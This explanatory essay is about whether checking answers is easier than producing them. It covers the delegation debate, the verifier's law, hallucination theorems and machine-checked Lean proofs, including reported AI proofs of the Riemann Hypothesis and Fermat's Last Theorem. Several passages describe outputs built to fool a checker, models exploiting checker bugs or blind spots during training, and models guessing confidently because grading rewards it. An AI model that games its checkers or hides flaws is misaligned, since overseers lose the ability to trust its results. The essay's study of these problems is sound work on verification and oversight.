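Some readers objected that the two tasks differ, because the writer picks one convenient program while the checker must handle any program submitted. If both face the same yes/no question, checking can't be harder than finding a proof, because the checker can ignore the supplied proof and run the finder's method. Others pointed out that the writer had withheld useful information. Multiplying two 300-digit primes is easy, but there is no known fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. The person who multiplied them could include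 the factors with the product.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines when generating a correct answer is easier than checking one, and when it is harder. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can always produce it can also check other answers by comparing them with it. A perfect checker, however, may have to test an exponential number of candidates to find the answer. Generating gets easier when more answers are correct. If a tenth of all possible answers are correct, random guessing takes ten tries on average to find one. Checking does not necessarily get easier, because the checker still has to classify borderline answers, nor does it always get harder. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and the last digit is enough to check whether any given number is.

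Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts that checking is sometimes harder but doubts that this matters to someone delegating work. He compares delegating to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches, measuring it may require special instruments and an argument about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, if someone asks for a program that stops and gets one whose stopping depends on a deep question in mathematics, they can ask for a simpler program.

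Wentworth replied that checking becomes hard when a claim covers all possible inputs, and especially when somebody is trying to get a bad answer accepted. "This code has no security holes" is a claim about every message that any attacker might send. A supplier who wants to hide a hole will look for code that seems fine to the checking tools and to the person using them, so that nobody thinks of sending it back.

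Christiano answered that security is hard because an attacker can concentrate on one weak spot while the defender has to guard everything. Confirming a hole that somebody else has found is usually easy, he said, even though finding it may be very difficult, and AI systems can do the finding. He asked for an example of a software vulnerability that would be really hard to confirm even from a correct report. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such cases even if they were common, so the lack of examples is weak evidence. He also pointed to jury trials, where lawyers explain the flaws in each other's arguments and jurors often still reach the wrong verdict. Another participant doubted the comparison because juries can be unreliable for reasons unrelated to following an argument.

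Their disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The claim that code has a hole has a certificate, the attack itself, which the owner can run on a test machine, but the claim that code has no holes has no certificate in general. Another participant asked how Christiano's method gets from finding holes to showing that there are none, since another hole may remain after each one is fixed. That objection holds, because the method provides only a record that capable searchers looked hard and found nothing. The record is useful evidence only if the searchers were able and willing to report what they found.

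Christiano's position is therefore strongest for software, where anyone with a copy of the program can reproduce a reported fault. It is weaker for Wentworth's example of a paper claiming that a protein plays a role in inflammation during skull surgery. A reader may find signs of manipulated statistics, or someone else may point them out, but if neither happens, the paper alone still does not contain enough information to tell whether the result is right.

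Asking for an answer that is easier to check works best if the customer sets the restriction in advance. Many websites have users write posts in Markdown, a much more limited notation than HTML, and generate the HTML themselves, because it is hard to verify that arbitrary HTML is harmless. People can likewise ask an AI system for a plain loop with a fixed limit, or for a spreadsheet calculation with every step visible.

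### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, draws a prediction from the difference between solving and checking. The "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

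1. everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
2. a checker needs only seconds per solution;
3. it can check many solutions at once;
4. its verdicts follow the true quality of the solutions closely;
5. solutions can be ranked by how good they are, rather than only passed or failed.

A good checker is very valuable in training because it lets a developer find a model's rare correct answers. If a model solves a problem on 5 percent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 60 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. But without a reliable checker, the developer can't tell which of the 60 answers are right, and so can't pick them out to train on. Majumdar notes that taking the most common answer doesn't solve this, because a plausible wrong answer may come up more often than the correct one.

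The fourth condition is the easiest to miss. A checker that is fast and uses few resources meets the second and third conditions even if it has a blind spot. Its speed and low resource use then let training find the blind spot quickly, as in the experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI systems have so far solved them. But he also observes that benchmarks tend not to become popular if they fail any of the first four conditions. Researchers therefore selected these tasks partly for being checkable, so the results support the prediction for checkable tasks but provide almost no evidence about others.

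Wei gives counterexamples to the idea that checking is always easier than producing an answer, including the essay and the diet mentioned earlier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them. Preparation can make some answers easier to check. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a checker with a list of famous players could verify many answers quickly, but would still need to research a name missing from the list.

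Some of Wei's favourable examples also depend on which claim is being checked. Wei says that a layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram is working properly. That is true of loading a page or posting a photo, but not of Wentworth's claim that the code has no security holes. Another example is finding the smallest hexagon that 11 hexagons of side 1 fit inside, a problem taken from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and tests candidate solutions. A program can confirm that an arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, so it can rank any two arrangements, which is all that training needs. Confirming that no smaller hexagon is possible requires proving a lower bound.

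The law also implies only that easy checking leads to capable models, not that a capable model's answers are easy to check, because the model will also answer questions for which no checker existed during training.

### Three theorems about hallucination

Several theorems deal directly with *hallucinations*, plausible but false statements in a language model's output. Each theorem depends on assumptions that a checker may be able to change, and none proves that AI outputs can never be reliable or that nobody can detect the errors, although people sometimes cite them as if they did.

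Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, assume that a computable function *f* gives the one correct output for every possible input. In their definition, a model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with *f* on at least one input. They prove that every computable model hallucinates with respect to some computable *f*.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. Let *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on be the states a model passes through in training, and let *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be all possible inputs. The function *f* is defined to differ from *h*₀ on *s*₀, from *h*₁ on *s*₁, and so on, so every state is wrong on at least one input. If *f*(*s*ᵢ) is chosen to differ from the outputs of *h*₀ through *h*ᵢ on *s*ᵢ, every state is wrong on infinitely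 many inputs. The same construction works for a list of models, as long as a program can generate the list.

The function in this proof is constructed only to differ from the models. Nothing in the proof connects it to birth years or any other question people ask. A model could answer any finite set of questions without error by storing a table of correct answers. Infinitely many errors may also be too rare to notice. A model that fails only on inputs longer than a billion characters fails on infinitely many inputs, but no user will ever see it fail. The main contention of a 2025 reply to Xu and colleagues is its title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Majumdar similarly objected in 2026 that such results prove that failure must occur without showing how much failure to expect on a given task.

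Xu and colleagues also list practical problems that no polynomial-time model can solve in every case. The result is unconditional for some of them, such as printing all strings of length *n* in a two-letter alphabet, which takes at least 2ⁿ steps because there are 2ⁿ strings. For others, including satisfiability, it depends on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP.

The paper doesn't count declining to answer as hallucination, and its main theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about *f* from a search engine or a database. The theorem also doesn't rule out a good checker. Since *f* is computable, a program that computes it could catch every wrong answer, but in practice nobody can write down such an *f* for all the facts in the world.

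Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a theorem that relates a *base model*'s errors in generating statements to its errors in classifying them. A base model has learned to imitate a large body of text, but developers have not yet trained it further to be helpful.

The classification test mixes equal shares of valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and errors, drawn at random from the set E of all plausible errors. The base model serves as the classifier. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If V is the set of valid statements, then

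generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ.

δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their true probability in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after ordinary training.

The proof follows from the two ways the classifier can fail. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and so generates it at least that often. If it rejects valid statements, a well-calibrated model still gives the rejected statements about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest goes to errors. The factor 2 appears because the classification error weights the error rate on each half of the test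 by one half.

Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, and "I don't know" is also a valid reply, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5 percent. If the model misclassifies 10 percent of the test and δ is 1 percent, at least 18 percent of what it generates is wrong. Errors are especially likely on facts without a pattern, because an unseen birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already shown a special case of this result, that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

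In this setting, generating is at least as hard as classifying, but the theorem compares error rates, not the work each task takes, and both rates can be high. It therefore doesn't show that checking is easy. It also excludes the kind of generator that Wentworth had in mind. A model that always replies "I don't know", or that only repeats memorised true sentences, never makes an error and may be useless as a classifier. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge such models. The bound does not constrain them because they imitate the training distribution badly, which makes δ large.

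A model can therefore avoid errors by abstaining, but in practice it often doesn't. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame the way developers grade models after the first stage of training. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises the score. The bound applies only to the model's own judgement of what is valid, so someone with access to the birth register can check a date as easily as before.

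In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) imagine a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. A detector must judge a model's outputs without knowing which world it is in. It reads true statements one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary, and every true statement appears eventually. After each one, it may ask finitely many questions of the form "Is this statement among the model's outputs?" and must then guess whether all the outputs are true. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on. They prove that a detector can always succeed if and only if a learner could identify the true world from the same examples. No learner can do this for most collections of worlds.

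For example, suppose a model outputs the claim that a certain program gives the right output for every whole number *n*. In one possible world the program works on all inputs, while in the others it works only up to some limit. The detector reads a list of inputs on which the program works.

- The adversary begins by repeating input 1. If the program worked only on input 1, this would be the complete list, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination.
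- The adversary then moves to input 2 and repeats it until the detector reports a hallucination again, then to input 3, and so on.
- The finished list contains every number. The program works on all inputs and the model was right, but the detector has accused it infinitely many times.

(The example in the paper itself seems to be a slip. Each world there contains the multiples of one unknown number, and Karbasi and colleagues state that no detector exists. But the smallest number on the list is eventually the unknown number, which identifies the world. The theorem does not depend on this example.)

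Detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds if the detector is also given false statements labelled as false. Every possible statement then eventually appears with a correct label, so the detector can simply treat the model as right until a statement labelled false turns up among its outputs. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with expert feedback.

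Neither half of the result applies to someone checking a single claim. The detector judges all of a model's outputs together, has unlimited computing time, and never has to indicate when its guesses have become final. If it has found no error so far, the user can't tell whether the model is right or the relevant label has yet to arrive. The labels also take work to produce. In the example, someone has to run the program on one input after another and already know what each output should be.

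## Checking a formal proof by machine

A formal proof can show in a finite number of steps that a program works on every whole number, which testing inputs one at a time can never do. People and AI models write these proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program that also checks them. The best-known recent AI-written proofs use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that now develops Lean, quotes a description of it as the "de facto choice" for AI systems that do mathematics. Proof writers usually build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and of theorems already proved in Lean.

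### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Programmers sort values into *types*. The number 3 has the type "whole number", and many compilers will reject code that adds it to a value of the type "date". Lean extends this idea to mathematics. Every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression, or *term*, of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement.

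Here is a complete Lean proof that if "p and q" is true, then so is "q and p":

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line introduces two propositions, p and q, and a proof h of "p and q" (the symbol ∧ means "and"). It ends with the goal, "q and p". The second line is the proof, which Lean checks as follows:

1. The term `h` has type `p ∧ q`, so `h.right` has type `q` and `h.left` has type `p`.
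2. The angle brackets build a proof of an "and" statement from proofs of its two halves, in order. The goal `q ∧ p` therefore needs a term of type `q` followed by a term of type `p`.
3. The two terms in the brackets have those types, so Lean accepts the proof.

If the author had written `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, Lean would have rejected it, because `h.left` has type `p` where the goal needs `q`.

The theorem is a function that takes p, q and h and returns a proof of "q and p". Similarly, the proof of a theorem about all whole numbers is a function that takes any number *n* and returns a proof about *n*. Lean checks the function's type once, without running it on particular numbers, so a finite check can cover infinitely many cases.

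Lean can check calculations the same way. The line `theorem product : 83 * 97 = 8051 := rfl` uses `rfl`, the proof that anything equals itself. Lean multiplies out the left side, gets 8051, and accepts the proof. It would reject the proof if the right side were 8061.

Few people write long proofs directly as terms. They write commands that tell Lean to simplify an expression or search for a suitable lemma, and Lean turns the results into a term. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes two parts of the program. The *elaborator*, which is huge and extensible, translates what the author wrote into a minimal language, and the small *kernel* only checks terms in that language. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, notes on an MIT lecture, describes this as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms. A mistake in the elaborator, or in the model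 that wrote the commands, normally produces a term that the kernel rejects. The term is the certificate, and its validity doesn't depend on who found it or how.

### The audit

A message that the code compiled is not enough to establish a famous theorem. Xataka reports that on 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four questions to ask about any "Lean-verified" proof. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The next section covers the first question, and an auditor can answer the other three in five steps.

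In *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community asks authors to publish a whole project, including the files that fix the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, so that other people can compile it independently. The auditor should rebuild from the source and ignore any compiled files in the download. The auditor should also check that the build includes the file with the main theorem, because a project can compile without errors while skipping that file. Some claimed proofs cannot be compiled at all. In April 2025 a user of the Lean community (2025) forum announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Other users first found an empty repository, and then a file that could not compile and seemed to be several Lean files pasted together, partly in the syntax of an older version.

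Checking a Lean proof includes listing the axioms it relies on, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms swap` does this for the theorem `swap`, which relies on none. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. The first makes statements that imply each other equal, the second makes related objects equal when a construction groups them together, and the third allows choosing an element from any collection that has one. An author could add a fourth axiom stating the Riemann Hypothesis and then "prove" it in one line. The file would compile, but the listing would show the extra axiom.

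In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. A false theorem such as `theorem wrong : 83 * 97 = 8061 := sorry` therefore compiles, with a warning. A text search finds every `sorry` in the project, including harmless ones in lemmas that the main theorem never uses. Listing the main theorem's axioms is more precise, because the list includes `sorryAx` only if the theorem depends on a `sorry`.

Lean is a general-purpose programming language, and its files can run code while they compile. *Verifying leangoppa* (cr.yp.to, 2023), a guide to checking a Lean proof about error-correcting codes, warns that malicious code anywhere in the project or in Lean itself can spoil the verification or destroy files. For example, such code could add a theorem to Lean's memory without the kernel checking it, and the axiom listing might still look clean. An export program avoids this by writing every definition,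 statement and proof term to a file that contains no executable code.

Other checkers can replay the exported proof. Each starts with an empty memory and rechecks every term in the file. If malicious code slipped a theorem past the kernel, the theorem's proof term will be missing or have the wrong type. A tool called Comparator also checks that the exported theorem matches a reference statement and uses only permitted axioms.

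In December 2025, Jason Rute asked on the Lean community (2025) forum for good documentation of these requirements and for Comparator to be "battle-tested" before anyone needed it, and that need arose eleven months later.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a statement about the zeros of a particular function. It implies that the prime numbers are distributed about as evenly as possible. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* counts 20 dated steps in the note, covering about six weeks of work from 6 October to 16 November.

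According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose the direction, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". Mathematicians often resolve doubts about a proof by questioning its author, but that would have been of limited use here.

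He published only the Lean code, without a conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the theorem's statement and its proof. In a joint statement quoted in Mint (2026), they expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. All 175,187 files compiled. He also had the project rebuilt on a machine without a network connection, and ENTER.CO reports that the export matched the original byte for byte. This matters because malicious code might behave differently on different machines, or fetch something from the internet during the build. The export is 61.6 gigabytes, about 260 times the size of the Lean code, which Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse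 de Riemann* puts at 239 megabytes. The export is larger partly because it spells out what the source leaves to Lean's automation.

The five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, which also rules out a `sorry` anywhere beneath them. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, a one-line definition that he had not written. The replays gave these results by 22 November:

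| Checker | What it read | Result | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Each module separately | Accepted | – |
| Lean's official kernel | The full export | Still running | – |
| nanoda | The full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s, on 80 threads |
| con-leche | The full export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | The export | Accepted | – |
| lean4lean | Each module separately | Accepted, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps | – |

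The times cover only the last step of the audit, in which nanoda and con-leche read a finished export. They don't include compiling the source or writing the export. Both jobs must have taken less than about a day on the machines available, since dozens of people had compiled the library and checkers had read an export by the time the communities published their statement.

nanoda took 28 minutes using 80 threads, so a laptop would take longer. If every thread was busy throughout, nanoda used about 37 hours of processing, far less than the 16,000 processor hours it took to check the Pythagorean triples proof. The computing needed to check a proof depends on the number of steps and the work in each, and has little to do with the theorem's importance.

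The certified result covers the zeta function and a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that it doesn't cover every family of L-functions, so a result that assumes a broader version of the hypothesis remains conditional.

### What the check leaves to mathematicians

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, and that a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and, after at least two years, be generally accepted by mathematicians worldwide. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". According to IBTimes Australia, in December the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize,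 and no journal had published a complete account for human readers.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof extremely likely to be correct but said that no human understood it yet. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explaining some of the methods. The figure of 250,000 pages for a written version, repeated in press reports, was a joke for which Alpöge later apologised.

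A readable proof might be much shorter than the code. In October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, in a 49-page paper. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page. That required understanding the proof, and a kernel does not help decide which steps are essential.

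People had already certified a proof without fully understanding it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's that he still had doubts about. According to Lean FRO, the team, led by Johan Commelin, verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But Scholze had written that proof and could explain it, and nobody yet has that role for the Riemann proof.

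How much a missing explanation matters depends on what the reader needs. Many theorems in number theory begin "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds". Once a machine has checked a proof of some version of the hypothesis, anyone using a theorem that relies only on that version can drop the condition without knowing why the hypothesis is true. Someone who hopes to adapt the proof's method to another problem has to wait for an explanation.

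A rival proof shows how much longer checking takes without a formal version. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for twelve years without AI. The draft has no Lean version, so nobody can run the audit on it. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it is 900 pages long and mathematicians are still working through it, although Masullo had shared it with some of them months earlier.

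### Fermat's Last Theorem

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was already known, so the difficulty was putting it into a form that Lean could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run that began on 7 August 2026 and took about eleven days. The version Anthropic checked in August has 29,511 theorems, around 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines of code, not counting Mathlib. It uses only the three standard axioms and contains no `sorry`. Two external tools, Comparator and nanoda, accepted it.

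The people involved wrote one line of Lean stating the goal and sometimes commented on priorities. A team of Claude agents worked in parallel on a shared graph in which each node contained a statement and, once an agent had found it, a proof. The agents wrote the statements, reviewed each other's, and proved them. They followed Andrew Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects.

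The agents made mistakes. On the third day one agent planned a proof around a false claim about the denominators in certain series, and dropped the plan when another agent pointed out the error. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. These checks saved computing time, but the result would have been sound without them, because the kernel would have rejected any attempted proof of a false lemma. A reader can therefore ignore the 29,510 intermediate theorems and concentrate on the final statement and the definitions it uses.

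Predictions about the work were unreliable. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening. Buzzard had been leading a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura recalls that Buzzard laughed in April when someone asked whether AI would help.

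### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and another Clay prize is for settling whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI formulated its results fully in Lean. It also reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had posted related work with Alpöge hours earlier, had Lean-verified proofs too.

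De Moura says that OpenAI's proof is hundreds of thousands of lines long and that members of the community ran it through checkers they had built, which accepted it. The remaining mathematical dispute, which no kernel can settle, is over whether the theorem answers the original question, since it allows an outside force to act on the fluid. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result.

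In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model that produced its Navier–Stokes result. Superinteressante counts 377 mathematical results in that month's release. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports that many come with Lean proofs. It also reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

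The success of the Navier–Stokes audit is not evidence that a manuscript without a Lean file is correct. A mathematician still has to read such a manuscript, even if the same model wrote it and the Navier–Stokes paper. Where a Lean file exists, the reader has to check which theorem it proves, because an author can formalise a lemma and leave the main argument in prose.

### What remains to be trusted

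Lean's kernel has had bugs, and a proof that exploited one could be wrong even though Lean accepted it. As with other checkers, a model that keeps trying proofs until one passes may exploit such a bug by accident. Acceptance by an independent checker that the model never used during its search is therefore particularly good evidence that a proof is correct.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. If a proof has a one in a thousand chance of exploiting a bug in each of three checkers, and the bugs are independent, the chance that all three wrongly accept it is one in a billion. But the checkers, including nanoda in Rust and lean4lean in Lean itself, implement the same logic. If the rules of that logic allowed a contradiction,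 a faithful implementation in any language would accept a proof of a false statement.

The communities responded by using con-leche and con-ron, which, according to their statement, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. (ENTER.CO says nanoda has such a proof too, but the statement, as Mint reports it, names only the other two.) Such a proof is stronger than agreement between checkers because it covers the rules they share as well as their code.

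Checking a proof by machine still rests on assumptions. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean's rules, if they are consistent, cannot prove their own consistency, so any proof that they never lead to a contradiction must assume something beyond them. The proof about the checker also applies to its source code, while the auditor runs a compiled copy on a real processor. Repeating the check on different machines makes a hardware fault unlikely to explain the result, but a compiler bug could affect every copy.

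The export program is another shared component. A bug in it could write a different theorem to the export file from the one in the source. A correct checker still wouldn't accept a false theorem, because it verifies whatever is in the file, but the theorem it accepts might not be the one in the source. The auditor therefore has to compare the statement in the *export* with the reference, not just the one in the source file.

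Understanding AI writes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs. This leaves out the assumptions the programs share, but those pose little risk for this proof. Lean's logic has been heavily used for years, and Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at about zero. An auditor with limited time would do better to spend it checking the statement.

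### The de Bruijn factor, and who pays

The *de Bruijn factor* is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the same proof in ordinary mathematical prose. It is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who designed one of the first languages for machine-checked mathematics in the 1960s. A 20-line textbook proof that takes 80 lines of Lean has a factor of 4. Researchers usually compress both files first, so that long names and indentation don't count. Freek Wiedijk, who popularised the measure, found values of around 4 for several formalisations of textbook mathematics.

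The de Bruijn factor is much harder to pin down for the recent AI-written proofs. The two 1995 papers that completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem are 129 pages long, or 5,160 lines at 40 lines a page. The Lean proof has about 10.5 million lines, excluding Anthropic's generated boilerplate, which gives a factor of roughly 2,000. That overstates the factor, because the papers cite major theorems by Mazur, Ribet and others, which the agents had to prove in the cases they needed. The papers behind those theorems should be counted too. The Riemann proof has no factor yet because nobody has written an informal version, and the factor will depend on who writes it. For the quasi-Riemann proof, using Radziwiłł's half page as the informal version would multiply the factor by 98.

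For decades the factor was a rough guide to how much work a formal proof would take, since a person had to write every line. The QED manifesto, a 1993 plan for putting mathematics into checkable form, addressed the objection that hard proofs would take "some utterly ridiculous amount of work". MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* quotes its reply that expert users could need no more than ten times as long as a skilled mathematician takes to write a proof down.

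In practice, formalising a proof was often slow. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, from August 2025, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn says that formalising a one-page textbook proof took several days or even weeks, even with all the necessary concepts already in the computer. Bernstein (2025) was more optimistic in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, and used case studies to argue that authors could often include checked proofs without too much work. De Moura says that at Microsoft, proving a program free of bugs cost ten times as much as building it, so it was worth doing only in critical areas such as cryptography.

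Much of that work was unpaid. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem in which software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend volunteered to prove one piece at a time. Now that models write the code, a formal proof can be thousands of times longer than its informal version and take hardly any human time, but the company that runs the model pays for the computing. ENTER.CO reports that OpenAI spent 15 million dollars on its Navier–Stokes work, with 10,000 AI systems running in parallel, though the figure covers finding the proof as well as formalising it.

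The companies also depend on tools and a library that others pay for. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive 10m from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko* announced one gift of ten million dollars, and Lean FRO reports that it received the largest single donation in its history from Amazon in July 2026. Volunteers still do some of the work of making the results reusable. Anthropic says its Fermat code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept, so anyone who wants those theorems in the library will have to rewrite much of the code. Lean FRO is trying to automate this kind of work in a project called Tau Ceti, in which mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs and AI reviewers check every contribution against published criteria.

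Now that proofs are easier to formalise, readers can ask for a machine-checked version before they read one. De Moura says that when people write to the mathematician Terence Tao claiming to have proved a conjecture, Tao tells them to check the proof in Lean first. A mathematician quoted on the blog skybrian-links received a 12-page AI-generated counterexample in July 2026. He replied that he would not read informal mathematics written by AI, and asked the sender to formalise all of it. The sender had a model do so and wrote back four hours later.

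## Checking that the formal statement or test says what was meant

After a kernel accepts a proof, the reader still has to check which theorem it proves. Lean users call a formal statement that differs from the intended one a *misformalisation*. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, warned that something as simple as contradictory assumptions placed before the theorem could make a proof misleading. Boris Alexeev, a mathematician who replied to him, considered misformalisation the biggest problem among people who are not trying to cheat.

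### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

By default, Lean treats the numerals 1 and 2 as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and division of natural numbers discards the remainder. The Lean statement `1/2 < 1` therefore means 0 < 1, which is true and easy to prove but isn't the claim that one half is less than one.

Rute gave this example to Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc., whose AI agent Gauss had just formalised a strong version of the prime number theorem, and asked what the agent did after such a mistake. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, replied that it had happened a few times, and that the agent sometimes skipped the misstated lemmas and sometimes used them. People at the company checked the critical statements by hand. A misstated lemma with a valid proof is still true, so it can waste the agent's time but can't make the final theorem false. A mistake in the statement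 of the final theorem is more serious, because no later step uses the theorem, so none can expose the mistake.

Contradictory hypotheses are worse than a misread fraction, because they let an author prove anything at all. Here is a complete example:

```lean
theorem anything (x : ℕ) (h : 2 * x = 1) : RiemannHypothesis := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The author may have meant x to be a real number, in which case h would make it one half. But `ℕ` makes x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies h. The command `exfalso` tells Lean to look for a contradiction instead of proving the conclusion directly, and `omega`, which handles whole-number arithmetic, finds one:

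1. x is either 0 or at least 1.
2. If x is 0, then 2x is 0, which contradicts h.
3. If x is at least 1, then 2x is at least 2, which also contradicts h.
4. No case remains in which the conclusion would have to hold, so the theorem is true whatever the conclusion is.

The same two commands would prove the theorem if its conclusion were that the Riemann Hypothesis is false, or that 0 = 1. Every kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the theorem is true. The list of axioms doesn't reveal the problem either, because h is a hypothesis, not an axiom.

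Nobody can use this theorem to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, because they would first need a natural number x with 2x = 1, and none exists. An auditor can therefore test a theorem by asking for one example that meets all its hypotheses. Such an example proves that the hypotheses don't contradict each other. If the auditor can't find one, they can try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone.

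The bad hypothesis is easy to see here because it is on the same line as the conclusion. But Lean also lets authors declare hypotheses once for a whole part of a file, possibly hundreds of lines above the theorem. The command `#check` prints the theorem's full statement with those hypotheses included.

Some authors disclose their extra assumptions, but a reader has to look for them. *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) has a table showing how each of its results was established. Two of the theorems marked "Lean" depend on an added axiom that a computer search returns the value "true", while other results with the same mark do not. In *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (2026), the main formal theorems have no hypotheses, and the results from analysis that they rely on are also proved in Lean. A press release could describe all of these theorems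 as "verified in Lean", including the two that depend on the added axiom.

### Reading the Riemann Hypothesis

The library definition that Alpöge's proof had to match is short enough to read in full:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

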